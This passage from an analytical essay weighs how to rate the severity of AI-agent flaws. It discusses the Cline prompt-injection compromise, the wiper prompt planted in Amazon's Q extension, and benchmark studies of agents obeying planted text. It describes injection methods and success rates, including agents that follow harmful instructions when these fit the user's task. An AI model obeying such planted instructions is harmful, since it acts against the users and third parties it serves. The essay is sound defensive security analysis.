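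Most of the remaining disagreement is about what to rate. A user who had installed the tampered version needed to update Cline and remove OpenClaw, and Plate saw no need to replace passwords or keys. Low is a reasonable rating for that cleanup, but it would be much too low for the flaw in Cline's agent, which gave an outsider the power to publish any code under Cline's name. The advisory covers only the package and doesn't mention prompt injection, so its Low rating doesn't apply to the agent's flaw.

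### The wiper that didn't run

In the Cline case, the attacker got in through prompt injection, and the payload was ordinary software. At Amazon in July 2025, an intruder got in through an ordinary security mistake and planted a prompt as the payload.

An intruder targeted the extension that adds Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, to Microsoft's VS Code editor. AWS said in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the project's build system held an access token with too many permissions. The intruder used the token to add code meant to make the assistant delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon then included that code in an official release. Fortune (2025) reported that the release passed Amazon's verification and stayed public for two days. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times in total, according to SC Media's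 *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), although far fewer may have had that version.

AWS found that a syntax error kept the code from reaching the assistant, and said that no customer resources were affected. The intruder, however, told 404 Media (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*) that the wiper was defective by design and was meant to expose Amazon's "security theater".

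Amazon gave the release a CVE number, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) lists its scores as 4.0 under CVSS version 3.1 and 5.1 under version 4.0. Both scores are Medium and reflect a Low impact on integrity and no other impact. If the script had worked and deleted files, High ratings for integrity and availability would have raised the version 3.1 score to 7.7.

The lower score is right in this case, even though it is based on what the payload did. Everyone who installed the release received the same broken script, and an outsider can't replace it with a working one. With the Copilot flaw, the next attacker can write a new payload. The comparable weakness at Amazon was a token with excessive permissions, which the CVE record doesn't score.

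### Luck, intent or a real limit

The person who tampered with Cline seems to have chosen to do little harm, since anyone able to publish a package that installs OpenClaw could have published one that steals passwords. Bargury found that the same GitHub account had been testing a project through which the software company New Relic invited researchers to look for flaws, and he thought the evidence was consistent with a security demonstration. The Hacker News described the person's identity and aims as unclear. The tampering was not the kind of research that vendors' rules protect, because thousands of people downloaded software they hadn't asked for.

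The short exposure also helped limit the spread. StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but the maintainers took nearly eight hours to replace it. Plate counted 418,545 downloads of Cline over the previous month, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. The tampered version therefore spread at roughly the normal rate, and a week's delay might have brought the total close to 100,000.

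We can't tell whether the Amazon Q attack failed by accident or by design, because a deliberate syntax error looks the same as an accidental one. The intruder who planted the wiper had an obvious reason to say it was never meant to work, but also had enough access to do more and apparently didn't. Even if the script had worked, the model might have refused to wipe the computer. Nobody has shown that it would have refused, so that possibility shouldn't count for much.

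Two things seem to limit the harm from injections on the open web. Models ignored most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested, and many assistants that read web pages can do little beyond summarising them. Both limits depend on the product, and the second disappears when a company gives its browser assistant a payment card. An intruder's restraint is even less reliable, because the next person to find the same flaw may not hold back.

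### How often attackers use published flaws

As far as anyone can tell, attackers never use most published vulnerabilities of any kind. FIRST estimates that three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits, so an AI agent flaw that attackers did use would probably be unusual.

Two public systems help administrators find the flaws that attackers exploit or are likely to exploit. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by FIRST, uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws for which there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and US federal agencies must fix these by a deadline.

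In CVE records, CISA uses "active" for flaws that attackers are exploiting. It lists "none" for the Copilot, EchoLeak, Cursor and Semantic Kernel flaws and the Amazon Q release, so none of the five seems to be in the catalogue. CISA may have chosen "none" for Amazon Q because it was assessing whether anyone could exploit the broken script, even though an intruder had planted the code and Amazon had shipped it. A researcher who counts attacks by searching for "active" would miss the incident.

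The Cline incident is one of the clearest cases of someone using prompt injection against a real product, but Snyk lists no CVE number for it, so it can't have an EPSS estimate or appear in the catalogue.

EPSS estimates for agents also need care. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-8217* gives the Amazon Q release a 0.01 percent chance of exploitation, lower than for about 99 percent of scored vulnerabilities, which is plausible because its script can't run. The 7.2 percent estimate for EchoLeak in November 2026 is much less plausible, because Microsoft had fixed that flaw on its own servers by June 2025 and there should have been nothing left to attack. EchoLeak's publicity may have raised the estimate.

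A 30-day estimate can also look more reassuring than it is. If Cursor's 1.8 percent applied every month for a year, the chance of exploitation at some point would be about one in five. That is the chance of an attack somewhere in the world, and an individual company's chance is normally much lower.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how much harm a flaw could cause if somebody exploited it, and likelihood is the chance that somebody will. An administrator deciding which flaw to fix first needs to know the risk, which combines the two.

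Suppose one flaw would cost a company $1 million and has a 0.1 percent chance of being used against it this month, while another would cost $50,000 and has a 7 percent chance. The expected losses are $1,000 and $3,500, so the less severe flaw is the greater risk. This calculation requires losses measured in money or a similar unit. Multiplying a CVSS severity score by an EPSS probability estimate doesn't work, because CVSS scores only rank flaws.

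The lack of known attacks on agents is evidence about how likely an attack is. It is a good reason to fix another flaw first, but it doesn't justify a lower severity rating, because the harm a hijacked coding agent could do doesn't depend on how many criminals try to hijack one. A vendor that lowered the rating for this reason would have to raise it after the first attack, but customers would have preferred a warning beforehand.

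A harmless demonstration can make attacks more likely by teaching attackers the method, but how much more likely is uncertain. OWASP's AIVSS treats a working demonstration almost like an attack. The Cline case supports that approach, because somebody copied Khan's tests within a month, but Google's search of the web is evidence against it. The difference may be due to the reward. Khan's method led to the publishing credentials for a tool with more than 400,000 downloads a month, while a trap on a random website works only if a suitable agent visits.

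### Attacks that leave no record

Researchers would probably miss many successful attacks on agents. A hijacked agent uses the permissions its owner gave it, so the email it sends or the file it opens can look like normal work in the logs. The user may notice only a poor summary. Unit 42 rates intent because it can't see the results. The web searches are also incomplete, because Google's archives leave out most social media and any page behind a login, and no public archive contains the private emails and company documents through which an attack like EchoLeak would arrive. Keyword searches also miss injections with unusual wording, which a careful attacker has good reason to use.

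Early fixes also make the number of attacks hard to interpret. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and Salesforce fixed the Agentforce flaws, before the public knew about them. A lack of attacks on a flaw that no longer exists is weak evidence of how dangerous it was, and the vendor may have fixed it quickly because somebody rated it as severe. By contrast, Cline's maintainers left its flaw open for more than five weeks after Khan's first report, and an attacker found it in that time.

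## Whether to rate the mechanism or the impact

The strongest argument is for rating achievable impact, because customers need to know what an attacker could do to them. That rating assumes, however, that a flaw that lets a harmless payload through would also let a harmful one through. This was a safe assumption for most older software, but a language model may follow a harmless instruction and then refuse a harmful one. Recent experiments give some support to this concern, and they also suggest that whether a model follows a planted instruction depends heavily on how well the instruction fits the task the model is already doing.

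### Rating the mechanism

Attackers can usually swap one payload for another, so whether a demonstration opens a calculator or steals passwords depends more on the researcher than on the flaw. People who would rate the mechanism conclude that the payload shouldn't count at all. Two researchers who find the same flaw then get the same rating, even if one is cautious and the other reckless, and neither can raise it by doing damage. The vendor can also rate the flaw quickly, since it only has to identify what kind it is.

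Few organisations rate the mechanism alone. 0DIN comes close with its list of severities for six kinds of flaw. Automated scanners come closer, because they can't determine what a website's data is worth. *Reflected cross-site scripting*, an entry by the scanner maker Probely, lists a single score of 8.2 for that whole type of flaw.

An agent that makes payments and an agent that only picks background colours may obey planted text equally often, but only the first could give an attacker control of a bank account. If a vendor rates both flaws High because both are prompt injections, the rating doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, had a similar problem. It scored the threats under both CVSS and an OWASP risk rating, and many came out with the same severity. Most ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to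 break its own rules) were scored alike on both impact and ease of attack.

A supporter of rating the mechanism can reply that "prompt injection" is too broad a category, and that a much better one is "an outsider's text runs commands with the user's permissions", which excludes the agent that picks colours. This is a good reply, but it concedes part of the position, because the more a category specifies about the control an attacker gains, the closer the rating gets to achievable impact. The remaining difference is mostly the value of whatever the agent can reach, and a vendor scoring a product for all its customers rarely knows that anyway.

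### Rating the demonstrated impact

Anyone with a spare machine can check what a demonstration did, but predictions of disaster are easy to write and slow to refute. A vendor that rates only the demonstrated impact avoids arguing about hypothetical attacks.

None of the main scoring systems rates severity like this. The nearest examples are PointGuard's index, which gives more weight to observed evidence, and OpenAI's requirement that a hijacked agent perform a harmful action. The Low rating for the tampered Cline package also reflected what the package did, although its publisher could have released something far worse.

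The main objection to rating demonstrated impact, as the Cline case illustrates, is that the score depends on how far whoever ran the exploit chose to go. Researchers who follow the testing rules stop after opening the calculator, and an assessor who counts only that would score it 3.3 or even 0.0. The rating would have to rise after the first real theft, even though the flaw hadn't changed.

Defenders of this approach can answer that a restrained researcher can still demonstrate data theft between test accounts, but test accounts don't help when the exploit runs a command on the vendor's own server.

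Rating the demonstration is attractive mainly because outsiders can check the evidence. An assessor can keep that advantage by requiring checkable proof that an attacker gains some kind of access, then rating what the access allows.

### Rating the achievable impact

FIRST's scoring rules and Microsoft's bug bars both rate the impact an attacker could achieve. This helps an administrator decide whether to install a fix tonight, because that decision depends on what a criminal could do before the fix is in place. Like a mechanism rating, an achievable-impact rating doesn't depend on the demonstrated payload, but it also distinguishes an agent with access to a bank account from one that picks colours.

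The assessor has to make assumptions about permissions, reliability and deployment, and each can greatly change the severity rating. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One assessor could call these attacks unreliable, while another could point out that some succeeded against every model and that an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate.

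*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides figures for the second view. CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five planted tasks. The average success rate was 57 percent with one attempt at each task and 80 percent with 25. The agent ran on a Claude model from October 2024, so the rates are out of date, but attackers can still retry.

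Deployment matters as much. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first attacked models in a simple research program that lets an agent type commands. It then replayed 456 attacks that had worked, with the same model and task, in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22 percent) worked again. Some of that drop would probably have happened in the original program too, because the replay included only attacks that had already succeeded once, some presumably by luck. Even so, an assessor who took the research program's results as a guide to Claude Code could be badly wrong.

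Every rating involves assumptions, but an assessor who rates what an attacker could do with the flaw has to make them openly. A customer who disagrees with an answer in the vector string can change it. Rating only the demonstration assumes that the next person to use the flaw will be as restrained as the researcher, which is much harder to believe.

### How Chromium rates memory corruption

Browser makers faced a similar choice long before AI agents existed, with memory corruption flaws. These let an attacker damage a program's working memory, often as a step towards running their own code. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, runs web pages in sandboxed renderer processes, while the main browser process has the user's full privileges. The ratings below come from Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*.

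| Where the memory corruption happens | Rating |
|---|---|
| Browser process, reachable from a web page | Critical |
| Browser process, but only after the attacker has taken over a renderer | High |
| Renderer process, inside the sandbox | High |
| A graphics compiler in its own tight sandbox | Medium |
| Browser process, after taking over a renderer, and only when the browser shuts down | Low |

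Chromium gives one mechanism four different ratings, which is a good answer to the complaint that rating by mechanism makes everything High. It infers the achievable impact from the mechanism and the process reached. Its Critical level covers flaws that let an attacker read or write anything the user can. A researcher who shows memory corruption in the browser process doesn't have to steal a file to reach that level.

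The researcher still has to show a security problem. Chromium deliberately crashes in a controlled way when it runs out of memory, so a crash alone often doesn't prove one. Neither does opening a calculator without crossing a security boundary.

For agents, the obvious counterpart to the process is the set of tools and permissions that the planted text can reach. The comparison is imperfect, because Chromium's engineers decide what each process may do, while an agent's customers often connect the tools themselves. But Chromium sensibly keeps a Critical flaw Critical even if it exists only on Linux, or only for people who use accessibility features. By that logic, an injection dangerous only to customers who have connected a bank account should be rated by its danger to those customers.

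Chromium also keeps urgency separate from severity. A flaw that attackers are already using gets top priority and a target of seven days or less for a fix, whatever its severity rating, so nobody has to raise the rating to get the engineers' attention.

### How assessors rate the alert box

Cross-site scripting is closer to the calculator case because researchers often prove it with a harmless alert box. *Reporting Stored XSS*, an anonymous set of training notes, includes a sample report in which one website administrator uploads a file with a script in its name. When another administrator opens the file, an alert box appears, and the report then gives the CVSS answers. The notes carry little authority, but they show what beginners learn to do.

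What a script could do varies enormously. MITRE describes the consequences of cross-site scripting as ranging from an annoyance to complete account compromise. Public records tend to describe the control an attacker gains. A record in CIRCL's database for a flaw in PHPKB, a program for publishing help pages, says an attacker can inject "arbitrary web script or HTML", with no mention of what the finder's script did. (Its severity is Low, and the attacker needs high privileges.)

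Assessors still disagree about how much harm to assume. For a 2018 flaw in BigTree, a program for managing websites, CIRCL lists Low confidentiality and integrity impacts, which produce a score of 6.1. Probely assumes a High confidentiality impact for this whole class of flaw and gets 8.2, with all other ratings the same as CIRCL's. An assessor who counted only the effect of an alert box would get 0.0.

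So this precedent supports looking past a harmless payload, but it doesn't settle how far. The PHPKB and BigTree flaws differ from most agent flaws because a browser that runs a script to open an alert box will also run a malicious script, while an agent that follows a harmless injected instruction may still refuse a harmful one.

### Whether models obey harmful instructions less often

Models sometimes do consider this, so a calculator may prove less than an alert box does.

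An early measurement supports the concern. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divided its planted tasks into aggressive and non-aggressive ones, partly to see how often agents would refuse risky instructions. Indirect injection succeeded 32.7 percent of the time for the non-aggressive tasks and 22.4 percent for the aggressive ones, a drop of about a third. However, even the non-aggressive tasks made the agent use a tool of the attacker's choosing, so they weren't harmless proofs like opening a calculator.

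*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison, using seven models. It tests three kinds of planted instruction for each legitimate task. The first was a standard test, usually unrelated to the task, such as advertising a product. The second introduced an error, such as scheduling a payment for the wrong day. The third did something harmful that resembled the task, such as increasing the payment. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. AgentDojo is a set of simulated settings, including a bank and an office, for testing agents that use tools.

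| Model | Documents: standard | Documents: error | Documents: harmful | AgentDojo: standard | AgentDojo: error | AgentDojo: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 12.8 |
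| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 8.3 |

Every model followed the harmful instructions less often than the ones that introduced an error, as you would expect if models resist harm. On the document tasks, models followed the harmful instructions between a fifth and two-thirds as often as the error-introducing ones.

But every model also followed the harmful instructions more often than the standard ones, which for documents were often as harmless as an advertisement. Opening a calculator has nothing to do with most tasks, so it probably resembles the standard tests more than the errors. A researcher whose harmless payload fails might wrongly conclude that the agent is safe, when a harmful instruction that suited the task would have worked. The comparison is imperfect, because many of the standard AgentDojo tests are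 harmful themselves, such as changing a password, and Gong and colleagues checked success there differently.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) also found that every model carried out or attempted the planted malicious goal much more often when the goal was close to the user's task. Overall, agents did so in 546 of 1,200 runs. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of compliance documents for industrial products, compared kinds of payload over 3,000 trials. Instructions to leak data and instructions that merely broke the document's format both succeeded 61 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the task. Instructions to falsify information succeeded most often, at 74 to 97 percent.

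Success rates on CAISI's five tasks didn't correspond to how harmful the tasks were. Downloading and running a malicious script often succeeded. Emailing files to a stranger, deleting them and demanding a ransom succeeded much less often, but that task also had many more steps that could go wrong.

Explicit refusals seem to be rare. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models using only harmful planted instructions. On average, 19.6 percent of the attacks succeeded, yet no model explicitly refused more than 1 percent of the time. Most failed attacks seem to have failed because the agent ignored the planted instructions or couldn't carry them out. But models may have ignored the instructions because they looked harmful, so these results don't prove that harm makes no difference.

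In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robots, no model refused any instruction, including explicitly harmful ones, and indirect injections succeeded 82 to 91 percent of the time. Even when an agent does refuse, the attack can still succeed. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in 5 to 28 percent of the successful attacks counted in Agent Security Bench, the agent refused but also used the harmful tool.

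The size of the effect matters more to an assessor than its existence. If a theft payload succeeded half as often as the calculator payload did, the assessor might rate attack complexity High instead of Low. That would lower the Copilot score from 7.8 to 7.0, which is still rated High. Only near-total refusal would justify a much lower impact rating, and the vendor can test for that by trying a more serious payload on its own machines.

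### One injection, several victims

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test of swapping a payload. Its benchmark, StakeBench, measures who is harmed when a shopping agent obeys planted text. One experiment kept the same attack template and changed the requested action. Attacks that told the agent to buy a different product of the kind the user had requested succeeded 71 percent of the time on one agent and 79 percent on the other. The rates fell to 31 and 28 percent when the product was of another kind, and were 6 and 28 percent when the requested action was not a purchase. The two purchases are about equally harmful, so harm can't explain the difference in their success rates.

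StakeBench runs in a simulated online shop. The attacker can write only what a real customer or seller could write, such as reviews, ratings and product details. Wang and colleagues defined 12 kinds of harm to three parties: the user, the sellers and the platform. They wrote 22 attack templates, 13 of them for indirect injection, and adapted each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. Two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each attempted every case three times with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 3,168 runs. A language model judged the results and agreed with human reviewers about 90 percent of the time.

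Indirect attacks succeeded in 42 to 69 percent of runs, depending on the agent and model. The table groups the attacks by intended victim, and all its figures are percentages.

| Intended victim | NanoBrowser: attack succeeded | NanoBrowser: user's task disrupted | BrowserUse: attack succeeded | BrowserUse: user's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 49.5 | 18.5 | 50.5 | 18.8 |
| Seller | 60.0 | 35.0 | 56.7 | 38.7 |
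| Platform | 48.2 | 34.6 | 46.1 | 35.4 |

Attacks on sellers succeeded most often. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in fewer than one run in five, so the user would often see a finished order and suspect nothing. One injection can also harm several parties. A planted review that steers the agent to a particular product may leave the user with a good purchase, while a competing seller loses the sale and the shop's rankings become less trustworthy.

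A single impact rating is awkward here because the assessor has to decide whose harm to count. Microsoft's bug bar for AI covers stolen data and privileged actions on another user's behalf, so it fits the harm to the tricked shopper better than the harm to the competing seller. CVSS measures effects on data and systems, which don't include a lost sale.

The study measures how often each party is harmed, but not how much they lose, so it can't show that sellers are worse off overall. Wang and colleagues labelled every indirect template aimed at a user or seller as also harming the platform, so the finding that platform harm nearly always accompanies other harm partly follows from their labels. The results also cover only one shop and two fairly old models.

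The experiments give more reason to doubt fixed assumptions about reliability. Switching NanoBrowser from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, while the same switch in BrowserUse raised it by less than one. In another test, BrowserUse obeyed the planted text 71 percent of the time when it started from the shop's home page and 97 percent when it started at the text. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents getting lost before they reached the text. If so, the same attack could become more reliable as agents get better at navigating shopping sites.

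### Recording the parts separately

Several published proposals would split the rating into separate parts. CVSS already does this to some extent, since FIRST gives evidence of exploitation its own group of metrics. Nagaraja and Bahsi go further by attaching the impact to the attacker's goal. Two routes to the same goal can then differ only in how easy they are, so raters have to assess the impact only once for each goal.

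*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes scoring each flaw in a model from 1 to 10 on severity, reproducibility, breadth and novelty. Severity is the harm that could follow, reproducibility is how consistently the flaw appears across repeated trials, and breadth is how easily similar prompts trigger it. An exploit that opened a calculator once in 20 attempts could score high on severity and low on reproducibility. Reporting those scores separately is more informative than combining them into a middling overall score. Novelty matters to researchers but probably not to an administrator.

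*Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) proposes that software that predicts CVSS answers from a description of a flaw should also supply evidence for them. This would be useful for a harmless demonstration, since a reader could see whether a High confidentiality rating came from a stolen test file, the product's documentation or a guess.

Extra scores help rank exploits only if they vary from one exploit to another. *SkillVetBench* (2026) rates agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions, on five risk dimensions from 0 to 3 alongside CVSS. The extra dimensions caught some risks that CVSS missed. Skills that exposed data averaged only 1.84 under CVSS, although the language model used as a judge flagged them as suspicious. But average scores on the first dimension ranged only from 2.00 to 2.19 across the seven kinds of malicious skill. That separates malicious skills from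 good ones, which averaged 0.86, but gives little help in deciding which malicious skill to deal with first.

Every question added to a rating also adds work and subjectivity. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) describe manual CVSS scoring as resource-intensive and open to subjective interpretation. They tested whether language models could do the scoring instead. The models did well on some metrics, but they tended to get the same CVEs wrong, so combining their answers helped only slightly.

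Separate fields also have to be kept up to date. For the Copilot flaw, neither CISA's nor Microsoft's entry on exploitation reflects the public demonstration. There are over 100,000 new CVE records a year, so one extra minute on each would take about 1,700 hours.
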